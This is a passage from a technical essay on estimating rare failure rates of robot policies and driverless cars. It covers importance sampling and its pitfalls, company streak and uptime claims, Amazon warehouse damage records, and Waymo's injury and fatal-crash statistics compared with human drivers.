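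The rate applies to simulated ground on which every bump in the grid is equally likely. Nobody has shown that real ground has this mix of bumps, and the study did not test a physical Go2. Six rounds of training reduced the rate from 3.58 to 2.43 in 10,000. Much of the improvement came from changing the threshold for switching between the old and new policies, which reduced the rate further to 1.47.

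The hardware test used a different robot, an easier-to-measure failure rate and far fewer trials. He and colleagues trained a risk model on 99 scored attempts, using the positions of the banana and plate in the first camera image. They then ran 50 trials in scenes chosen partly by predicted risk. The 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate was about as narrow as 140 ordinary trials would give, so the method saved roughly two-thirds of the trials. The saving was much smaller than in the bottle example because failures were common and the risk score was imperfect.

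The weights in this test were very uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which was 12.4 for the 50 trials. For a kind of failure unrelated to the risk score, such as a motor fault, the 50 trials therefore carry about as much information as 12 ordinary ones. Twelve clean trials leave an upper bound of about 22%.

He and colleagues also obtained the hardware intervals by resampling the recorded trials, so the intervals do not account for a failure that could have happened in a heavily weighted scene but did not. They add that their results are not a safety certification. They kept the robot away from people because looking for failures can cause more collisions and dropped objects.

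### An upper bound that allows for missed failures

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound that remains valid even if the search for dangerous conditions misses some of them. They start with a set of conditions that a simplified calculation classifies as safe, and test it in a more realistic simulator.

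First, the researchers fit a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that needs little compute. It predicts whether an untested condition will lead to failure and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model is a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on the results of similar conditions. The researchers choose most new simulations near the predicted border between success and failure, and the rest at random. They then draw a shape around the predicted failure region.

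For the actual test, they draw a share α of the conditions from this region and the remaining 1 − α from ordinary operation. This is a defensive mixture. It caps every weight at W = 1/(1 − α), because even a condition outside the region appears in the test at least 1 − α times as often as in use. With n trials, an average weighted result Z, a sample variance V of the weighted results and a permitted error β, the upper bound is

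Z + √(2V × ln(2/β)/n) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)).

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control has to avoid hitting the car in front. The supposedly safe distances and speeds were based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the more realistic simulation allowed only 3. The true collision rate, according to 100 million ordinary simulations, was 0.845%. As the number of trials, n, grew, the amount by which the new bound exceeded the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the ordinary bound.

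The second system was a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that had to stay within a range of heights. The surrogate model missed some failures, so only 15% of the test conditions came from its predicted failure region. After a million simulations, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary testing and a true rate of about 1.37%. The tighter bound would hardly matter for a safety decision, and a failure rate near 1% would be far too high if failures caused injuries.

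The bound is of little use for small physical tests. Its last term remains large even if nothing fails, because it must cover possible failures outside the targeted region. In the bottle example, 50 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 35% at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 with the same half-and-half mix would take about 17,000 trials without a failure, while the simple rule for tests without failures would require 2,995 ordinary trials. The method suits simulators that can run hundreds of thousands of trials.

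DNV, which employs one of the researchers, says in its plain-language account *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee holds only if the test setup is sufficiently realistic and the operating distribution is right.

### Searches that settle on one kind of failure

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose the danger is contact between the arm and a person, and the simulator records the smallest distance between them in each run. The evaluator first estimates how often the arm comes within 30 centimetres, then how often those runs come within 15 centimetres, and so on until contact. The probability of contact is the product of these steps:

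P(contact) = P(within 30 cm) × P(within 15 cm, given within 30 cm) × … × P(contact, given the previous step).

If each of four steps has a probability of 10%, contact happens once in 10,000 runs. With 1,000 independent runs per step, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 19%. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 runs to reach the same precision. In practice, the method creates new runs for each step by slightly altering the ones that came closest to contact. These runs resemble one another, so the saving is smaller.

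The method requires a score that shows how close each run came to failure. It also works best when the evaluator can restart the robot from a slightly altered situation thousands of times, which is easy in a simulator but nearly impossible on hardware. Helal and Elvira (2025) explain in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that a version combining subset simulation with importance sampling can also converge on one kind of failure and miss the others. A search guided by distance to a person would probably not find a grasp that crushes a battery.

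Testing dangerous conditions more often can badly underestimate the failure rate if the sampler misses one type of failure. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated an F-16 fighter jet whose automatic system pulls it out of a dive while its angle sensors drift. The jet can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling, and ordinary simulation put the overall failure rate at about 6 in 10,000. Two standard samplers learned to produce only stalls, so their estimates were about one in a million, more than 99% too low.

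Repeating the runs or applying a standard quality check would not have revealed the error. The two samplers' estimates barely varied between runs. Both also scored higher on a measure of how well a sampler covers the known failures than the samplers Kruse and colleagues developed, which, unlike these two, found ground collisions. The samplers from Kruse and colleagues still underestimated the rate by 49% and 64% on average. Kruse and colleagues could detect the errors only because they could compare the estimates with the result of ordinary simulation. An evaluator who uses importance sampling because ordinary testing would take too long has no such result.

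### Predicting which conditions will cause trouble

Evaluators have to choose which dangerous conditions to stage, and intuition is a poor guide. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

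Their system, RoboART, predicts such drops in success rate without running the robot. An image generator edits 100 normal starting images for each condition, for example by adding a person or turning the light blue. The system compares the policy's internal response to each edited image with its responses to training images, and flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. Majumdar and colleagues set this threshold so that the share of normal images left unflagged matched the policy's normal success rate. The share of edited images left unflagged is the predicted success rate under the new condition.

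To check the predictions, the team ran each of the two policies on a physical robot at least 20 times under each of twelve changed conditions.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and real rankings of the conditions | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error of the predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is plausible for the first policy. But chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so the predictions for the second policy were probably substantially wrong. The rankings are more useful. When the team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst, its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

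The rankings can also help an evaluator decide which conditions to include more often in a physical test. RoboART examines only the first image of each attempt, so it cannot detect problems that develop later or that a camera cannot see, such as an unusually heavy object. A physics simulator can vary such hidden properties. *ROBOGATE* (2026) uses one to search for the boundaries between success and failure when a robot picks up and places objects, but notes that these boundaries apply to the simulator and still need physical confirmation.

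### Frequencies and safe staging

An importance-sampling estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If bottles make up 0.3% of objects instead of 0.1%, the rate of broken bottles triples. Measuring the frequency takes many observations but doesn't require a robot, because the buyer could count bottles in order records or in video of people doing the same work. If the buyer finds 10 bottles among 10,000 objects, the 95% interval for their frequency runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if the robot's 20% breakage rate were known exactly, the severe failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to 3.7 in 10,000.

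Combinations of conditions are harder to count. *ROBOGATE* varies properties such as size and mass independently, although larger objects tend to be heavier. In a warehouse, assuming independence can hide a danger. Suppose sunlight dazzles the camera in 1% of attempts and a worker reaches into the bin in 1%. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 attempts. If workers reach in because the dazzled robot has stopped, the events could coincide up to once in 100. The policy then affects how often these conditions occur, so frequencies recorded before the robot arrived may no longer apply.

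Evaluators also need a safe way to stage each condition. On a test track, Liu and colleagues used a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low, motorised platforms that a real car can drive over. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving software avoided a collision in all ten cases. Ten cases without a collision are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it would crash in less than 26% of similar cases.

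A dummy has to resemble the real thing in every way that affects the policy. A foam hand may look different enough from a real one to change the robot's movements, and then the measured failure rate is wrong for people, however many trials the evaluator runs. For a hazard such as a battery fire, the evaluator can stage only the first step. An inert battery of the same size, weight and stiffness would show how often the gripper squeezes hard enough to damage a real one. Separate tests in a fireproof chamber could estimate the probability that a damaged battery catches fire.

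## What long uninterrupted runs and commercial use show

An estimate from staged hazards depends on knowing how often each hazard occurs in use. Robots that work long shifts encounter hazards at their real frequency, and the largest warehouse fleets attempt more picks in a day than one laboratory robot could in several years. But most records of this work come from the companies that build the robots, which can choose which runs to publish and which events to count as failures.

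### Streaks from a longer record

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist presented GEN-1, a policy that learns each new task from about an hour of robot data. The company reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Those averages match the published results for three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones). The company does not state how many trials they are based on. It also shows videos of long streaks "without intervention".

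The table treats every repetition in a streak as a success. The third column shows how many trials a policy with a 99% success rate needs, on average, to produce such a streak. The last column applies only if the company did not pick the streak out of a longer record.

| Task and streak | Chance at 99% success | Average trials needed at 99% success | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
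| T-shirts, 86 | 42% | 137 | 3.4% |
| Phones, over 100 | 37% | 173 | 3.0% |
| Boxes or vacuums, over 200 | 13% | 646 | 1.5% |
| Packing blocks, over 1,800 | 1 in 72 million | 7 billion | 0.17% |

A streak of 200 is weak evidence that a policy does better than 99%, because a policy with 99% success needs only about 650 filmed trials on average to produce one. No realistic amount of filming would produce a streak of 1,800 at 99% success, so GEN-1 must be better than that at packing blocks, provided that every repetition without intervention was a success. How much better we can infer it is depends on how many trials the streak was selected from. A policy that fails in 0.2% of trials needs about 17,900 trials on average to produce such a streak, and one that fails in 0.1% needs about 5,100. A reader who knew the total number of trials and failures could ignore the streak and calculate an ordinary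 bound on the failure rate.

The tasks are selected too. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it has tried do not reach 99%, so a buyer can't assume the block-packing result applies to a new job. The company also says GEN-1 improvises, for example by reaching for falling objects, and warns that such behaviour can be a liability. Reaching for a falling phone may prevent a failure that would end the run, but the same movement could hit someone standing beside the robot.

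### Figure's 200-hour livestream

A run that a company announces in advance is better evidence than a streak it picks out afterwards. In May 2026 Figure AI livestreamed its humanoid robots sorting packages. *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* (Humanoid Guide) cites a Business Insider report that the robots worked at the company's headquarters and that the original aim was an eight-hour run. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (TechRepublic) quotes chief executive Brett Adcock, who said the company kept going after "zero failures". *Humanoid Robots Process 250K Packages Without Failure* (Human Progress) quotes an Interesting Engineering report that the stream eventually covered 200 hours and nearly 250,000 packages.

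With no failures, the rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.015 failures per hour and 1.2 per 100,000 packages. Extending a test because it is going well does no harm here, despite its resemblance to the stopping problem described earlier. The hourly bound is too low only if the robots run for more than three times their true mean time to failure without failing, which has a 5% chance of happening no matter when the company decides to stop. This requires that timing start at the announced beginning and that the company not redefine failure during the test.

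The weak point in this evidence is the definition of failure. Adcock spoke of zero failures, but the Interesting Engineering report says only that the robots had no "hardware failure", which is a much narrower claim. A robot with working hardware can still put a package on the belt with its barcode facing the wrong way, or pause and try again. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) notes that Figure claimed 95% accuracy in an earlier one-hour demonstration of a similar task. If the robots in the livestream mishandled even 1% of packages, they made about 2,500 errors.

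Ten mishandled packages would raise the upper bound on mishandling from 1.2 to 6.8 per 100,000, and 2,500 would put the estimated rate at 1,000 per 100,000. The bound on hardware failures would stay the same. A pause affects throughput, but it would count as a failure only if the definition of failure included a time limit.

The robots also took turns, so the 200 hours measure how long the workstation ran. If four robots shared the work equally, each ran for 50 hours, and a fault that takes 100 hours of wear to develop could not have appeared. If the company could swap out a robot that was starting to malfunction, the line would keep running even though that robot had effectively failed.

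### Failed items and interventions

In 2025, Dyna Robotics had a pair of robot arms fold restaurant napkins for 24 hours. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the arms folded more than 700 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate above 99.4% and no human intervention. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports more than 850 napkins. These figures imply about four or five failures, and either total gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of roughly 0.2% to 1.5%.

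The same run therefore had several failed items and no interventions. If the robot folds a napkin badly, drops it in the bin and takes the next one, nobody has to help, but the restaurant still receives a bad napkin. An item can also succeed after an intervention. If a person frees a stuck gripper and the robot then finishes the job, the item counts as a success, but the intervention still takes someone's time. Gao and colleagues give the example of a laboratory robot that has perfect uptime over a whole shift but gets little done on its own because a person repeatedly has to rescue its samples.

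The definition of success can matter even more. A press release carried by the Winchester Sun compares this policy, DYNA-1, with its successor, DYNA-2. Both completed 99.9% of tasks in the company's evaluations. At a customer's site that neither had been trained for, 87% of DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. A buyer who relied on DYNA-1's task completion rate would have expected 0.1% of items to be bad, when more than half could have been.

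### Mean time between interventions

Companies often summarise long runs by the average time a robot works before it needs help:

mean time between interventions = operating time / number of interventions.

*Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, applies this measure to one-hour runs. A humanoid robot took objects from two full bins and dropped them into boxes moving on a conveyor. An attempt counted as an intervention if it ran out of time or the operator aborted it, for example with an emergency stop. The operator then reset the scene and the run continued. After five interventions in a row, the operator shuffled the objects in the bins. If a bin was nearly empty and the robot failed three times in a row, the operator refilled it. These rules keep one awkward pile from dominating the result, but in a warehouse someone would have to do the shuffling and refilling.

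The Habilis-β policy completed 124 tasks in one hour, with a mean of 137.4 seconds between interventions, or 26 interventions in total (3,600 ÷ 137.4). If the interventions occurred independently, the 95% interval for the mean time between them is 94 to 212 seconds. A version of π0.5 trained on similar data needed 38 interventions. Two policies with the same underlying intervention rate would differ by at least this much about one time in six, so one hour is too short to tell which policy is more reliable. The difference in completed tasks is much clearer, with 124 for Habilis-β and 79 for π0.5.

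The success rate in this test was 82.7%, calculated as 124 successes out of a total of 124 successes and 26 interventions. This means every failed attempt counted as an intervention, whereas none of the failed napkins in Dyna's run did, so the two companies' intervention figures are not comparable.

Time limits also affect the mean time between interventions. In the simulated version of the test, the limit was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 seconds for the third, an average of 20 seconds. The policy GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and still scored 20.4 seconds. A robot that never moved would score 20 seconds, and doubling the time limits would double its score.

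A faster robot can look less reliable when measured by mean time between interventions. When the developers trained Habilis-β to move faster in simulation, it completed 573 tasks an hour instead of 251 and its success rate rose slightly, but its mean time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds. It needed help more often per hour but less often per completed task (about 0.16 times instead of 0.20).

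If a run has no interventions, the formula divides by zero. The rule of three still gives a lower confidence bound on the mean time, about a third of the run's length.

| Run | Length | Event that did not occur | Shortest compatible mean time between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, sorting car parts into kits | 1 hour | Intervention | 20 minutes |
| Dyna-1, folding napkins | 24 hours | Intervention | 8 hours |
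| Figure, sorting packages | 200 hours | Hardware failure | 67 hours |

Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse robotics company Nomagic, says that automation often stops being profitable if a robot needs a person even once an hour (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). A robot that needs help once an hour on average still has a 37% chance of getting through a given hour alone, so one hour without help is weak evidence that it needs help less often than that. Showing that it needs help less than once a month would take about 90 days of continuous running without an intervention.

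### Robots at customers' sites

Nomagic (2026) announced in May that it was using a vision-language-action policy in the warehouse of Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. The policy handles some situations where the robots used to get stuck and call for help. According to Kahn, Nomagic says this roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robot.

Production work can easily provide enough data for such a claim. Detecting a halving takes about 70 interventions in total, by the formula used earlier to compare rare failure rates. A robot that originally called for help once an hour would produce that many in about four days, with half the time spent on the old system and half on the new. The larger uncertainty is whether the two periods were comparable, since easier items or a change in what counts as "caused by the robot" could also lower the rate. Nomagic did not give the rate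 before or after the change, so the drop could be from ten calls an hour to five or from one call a week to one a fortnight.

The measured rate also depends on the software around the policy. Wulfmeier, in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that today's models fall well short of the success rates that production requires, so Nomagic's older, conventional software acts as a "harness" that catches the model's errors. This is sensible engineering, and it resembles the separate safety functions described earlier. But Nomagic expects better models to make parts of the harness unnecessary. If it removes those parts, the earlier record will no longer describe the system in use, because some of the successes depended on them.

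People provide a similar backup at other sites. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its policies. Weave's robots fold laundry in San Francisco, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Including Weave's own data in the policy's initial training halved the number of interventions per load. Ultra's robots pack online orders, and one worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If this means the share of time without human control, as it does in Weave's figures, an eight-hour shift included about 17 minutes of human help. The percentage doesn't show whether this was one long intervention or a hundred of ten seconds each.

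A safety claim about a policy depends on what would have happened without human help. Suppose the policy is about to cause a fire by closing the gripper on a battery, and a remote operator stops it. The customer's records will list an undamaged battery and a correctly packed order. The only trace of the danger is an intervention, which looks the same as one for a crooked label unless the operator records the reason. A low damage rate at such a site therefore reflects the combined performance of the policy and its human supervisors.

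Some company figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, cites Figure's report that its robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles. That total measures the factory's output and does not show how many parts the robots handled or dropped. Plus One Robotics (2026) announced 2 billion successful picks, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. Its robots also work with "humans in the loop", as Robotics 24/7 reported in *Plus One Robotics Parcel Handling Systems Surpass 500M Picks*.

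### Warehouse records with damage counts

A much more informative record comes from Amazon. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves and has performed more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers checked every outcome of the most recent 100,000 attempts, including damage to the item or those next to it. The hourly figures below assume the robot's average pace in March 2025, which was 224 stowed items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

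| Outcome | Number in 100,000 attempts | Approximate number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85,859 | 224 |
| Robot kept the item for another try | 9,311 | 24 |
| Item fell to the floor | 3,767 | 10 |
| Other defect, such as an overhanging item | 819 | 2 |
| Damage | 244 | 0.6 |

The damage rate is 0.24%, with a 95% interval of about 0.21% to 0.28% if the events were independent. A few dozen trials could not come close to this precision, since fifty trials at the same damage rate would have an 89% chance of showing no damage.

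With 244 cases, Hudson and colleagues could also break the damage down by cause. More than a quarter happened when items hit the floor, 14% when the robot pushed books into the shelf, and 10% when the gripper crushed light boxes. Gripping light items less firmly would probably fix the crushing. Damage to books is harder to prevent because it can start with a very small overlap between the pages and a neighbouring object.

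A record like this also provides the frequencies that importance sampling needs. Elastic bands run across the front of each shelf, and the robot failed to clear them completely in 4.8% of attempts. Those attempts accounted for 19% of all dropped items. The robot therefore dropped an item in about 15% of attempts with a band in the way, compared with 3% of the others. An evaluator could stage attempts with a band in the way in a laboratory and weight the results by the 4.8% frequency.

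The robot still didn't handle the warehouse's full range of goods, because a person checked each item first and kept out unsuitable ones such as liquids. The system also combined learned perception with movements programmed by engineers, so its damage rate can't be used to estimate that of a policy that learns its movements from demonstrations.

Amazon's Robin package-sorting robots, which use a learned model to choose where to grasp, provide far more attempts but less detail. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 200 million picks with a success rate of 98%. It also compares six ways of choosing a grasp, with about 1.16 million picks each. The best method failed in 6.3% of picks and the standard one in 7.72%, a difference far too large to be chance. A simpler variant of the standard method,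 which ranked packages only by height, failed in 7.76% of picks, which was statistically indistinguishable from the standard method even with 2.3 million picks across the two.

Test conditions can affect the measured success rate even when the number of picks is very large. The method that succeeded on 98% of picks across the fleet succeeded on only 96.2% in a separate sample of about 90,000, which is nearly twice the failure rate. Sampling error at that size is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap. The two sets of picks must have differed in their conditions or in how failures were recorded.

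### Which exposure counts

The main advantage of commercial fleets is the number of attempts they make. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin fleet had handled over 2 billion packages by late 2023, at up to 6 million a day. At that peak rate, a fleet completes the 3 million attempts needed for a one-in-a-million bound in half a day, while a single laboratory robot would take 17 years.

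But an attempt counts towards such a bound only if someone would have noticed and recorded the failure. Amazon's system detects dropped items automatically, so it can count drops across the whole fleet. Damage is harder to detect. Hudson and colleagues relied on people to identify it, which would be impractical for 6 million packages a day. Li and colleagues classify failures as finding no possible grasp, dropping a package or picking up several at once. None of these categories covers damage, so two billion picks could include thousands of crushed parcels without changing the published success rate.

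The relevant exposure for injuries is the time people spend within reach of the arm. Rivière and Denain note that Vulcan, an Amazon robot that picks and stows items, operates in a zone without people. A billion picks behind a barrier would show that the barrier works, but the policy would never have had to avoid a hand. If the company then removed the barrier, it could not use those picks to support a claim about bystanders. Driverless cars have far more relevant exposure because they share the road with people.

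Software updates also split the attempts among different versions of a policy. Suppose a smaller company runs ten robots, each making 200 attempts an hour for 16 hours a day. They make 224,000 attempts a week, enough to bound a failure rate at about 1.3 in 100,000 if no such failure occurs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 94 days without a failure. If the company retrains its policy every week, no version runs that long, and the company can't simply add the weeks together. Companies have a strong incentive to keep retraining, since every intervention gives them an example to learn from. Ultra, for instance, uses data from its interventions to improve the next model.

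Failures in a fleet can also cluster. Li and colleagues traced a large share of their model's mistakes to hardware problems such as faulty suction cups, which can spoil many picks in a row on one robot. A bad update is worse because it can reach every robot at once. A hundred robots running the same software for a day give a hundred robot-days of exposure to worn parts, but only one day to see what happens when a shared server goes down or a new kind of packaging arrives. The buyer would learn more from a year's records at several sites, broken down by software version and severity, than from a larger total without those details.

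## What the road record of driverless cars shows

The public safety data on driverless taxis is better than the data on any other robot that works among people. These taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same places. Even so, the data supports much firmer conclusions about injuries than about deaths.

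### The RAND calculation

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than people. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule for tests without failures, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

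If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an average of μ = 1.09 × n deaths in n hundred million miles, and the chance of at most one death would be e^(−μ) × (1 + μ). That chance falls to 5% when μ is 4.74, which gives n = 4.35.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
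|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had a death rate close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than people, developers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

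The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are far larger. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has about 3,000 cars that together drive over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes 16 months. But Waymo drives these miles after release, so passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the company gathers evidence.

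### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human crash rate as known exactly, which has little effect on them because people drive billions of miles in the same areas.

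| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeway crashes. Because crash rates differ between parts of a city, Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

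Police never hear of many minor injury crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers over the same distance would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%.

The percentage reduction in injury crashes varies between cities mainly because the human crash rate does. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If the human rate were as low everywhere as it is in Phoenix, Waymo's cars would still have had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

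Researchers outside the company also found fewer crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used federal crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than people. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for people.

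### Fatal crashes

At least two fatal crashes involved Waymo's driverless cars during those 271.3 million miles. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, empty Waymo in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. NBC Bay Area called the multi-car wreck the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but that car had a safety driver.

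The second crash happened in Tempe in September 2025. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles an hour.

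A third death occurred after the June cut-off and outside the five areas. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

According to these accounts, other drivers or riders started all three crashes, although the Tempe account comes largely from Waymo. Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of fault, and the company does not publish its own view of who was responsible. Including all crashes makes the comparison fair, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. Anyone who excludes deaths that Waymo did not cause would have to exclude the same kind of deaths from the human figures.

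Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles correspond to 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The human figure of 1.09 lies well inside that range, so the record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars have fatal crashes more or less often than human drivers. With two deaths, it would take 578 million miles to show a rate below the human figure, according to the table above. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about a year and a half, but another death would raise the requirement.

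The 1.09 figure is also an imperfect comparison because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's statistics count each of its vehicles that crashes. If two human drivers collide and one dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. The human rate of fatal crashes per vehicle is therefore probably higher than 1.09, which would favour Waymo. The national figure also includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes but says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

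The count of three serious crashes is provisional too. Waymo's earlier figures, through December 2025, also imply three, so roughly the next 100 million miles apparently added none. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report recording a death or an incapacitating injury. In June 2026 an SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, which is probably the Tempe death rather than this one. Adding the Scottsdale crash would lower the overall reduction only from 95% to 93%.

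### Why injuries gave an answer before deaths

The distance needed to show that a fleet is safer depends mainly on how many events human drivers would have over that distance. A fleet with 80% fewer events than human drivers has an 87% chance of showing an improvement, at 95% confidence, over a distance in which human drivers would average 6.3 events.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the true reduction is 80% |
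|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 3.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 578 million |

Published studies reported a reduction in injury crashes before they reported one in serious-injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) recounts that Waymo researchers reported an 80% lower injury-crash rate in 2024, after 7.1 million miles. By January 2025, after 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues could show a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Deaths are about 350 times rarer than injury crashes, so a fleet that can show within its first few months whether it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers can need years to show the same for deaths.

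### Minor crashes and hard braking as substitutes

Because deaths are so rare, it is tempting to use a more frequent event as a substitute. The calculation would be

death rate = rate of minor crashes × deaths per minor crash.

The calculation requires the last factor, which is known for human drivers, to be the same for driverless cars, but the crash record suggests that it is not. Rear-end collisions make up 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected of human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If one kind of crash is deadlier than the other, the total of both does not predict deaths well.

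The estimated reduction also depends on the severity of the crashes used as a substitute for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries. Extending this trend would predict an even larger reduction in deaths, but the deaths so far do not confirm it. Human drivers have about one death per 350 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict 0.5 deaths, and there were at least two. With 0.5 deaths expected, two or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The comparison is rough because it combines a national death rate with injury rates from a few cities, but it does not support assuming that deaths have fallen as much as injuries.

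Crashes in which the Waymo did nothing wrong may explain part of the difference. Careful driving prevents many collisions at intersections, but a stopped car can do little about a speeding driver behind it. Very minor contacts are even less informative. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour.

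Hard braking is more frequent still, and the car's sensors record it, but it can indicate either danger or good driving. In Santa Monica, a Waymo going about 17 miles an hour braked before it struck a child outside a school. By Waymo's account, reported by The Verge Today, the car had slowed to about 6 miles an hour at impact, and the child had only minor injuries. A car that failed to notice the child would have recorded no hard braking and done much more harm. So a drop in hard braking is reassuring only if the car still stops whenever it needs to.

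Substitutes are still useful for finding problems early. If crashes with cyclists suddenly doubled, engineers could investigate without waiting for a death. Using substitutes to claim a low death rate requires more evidence, ideally from several fleets with enough recorded deaths to show how the death rate and the substitute rate move together.

### Disputes over the comparison

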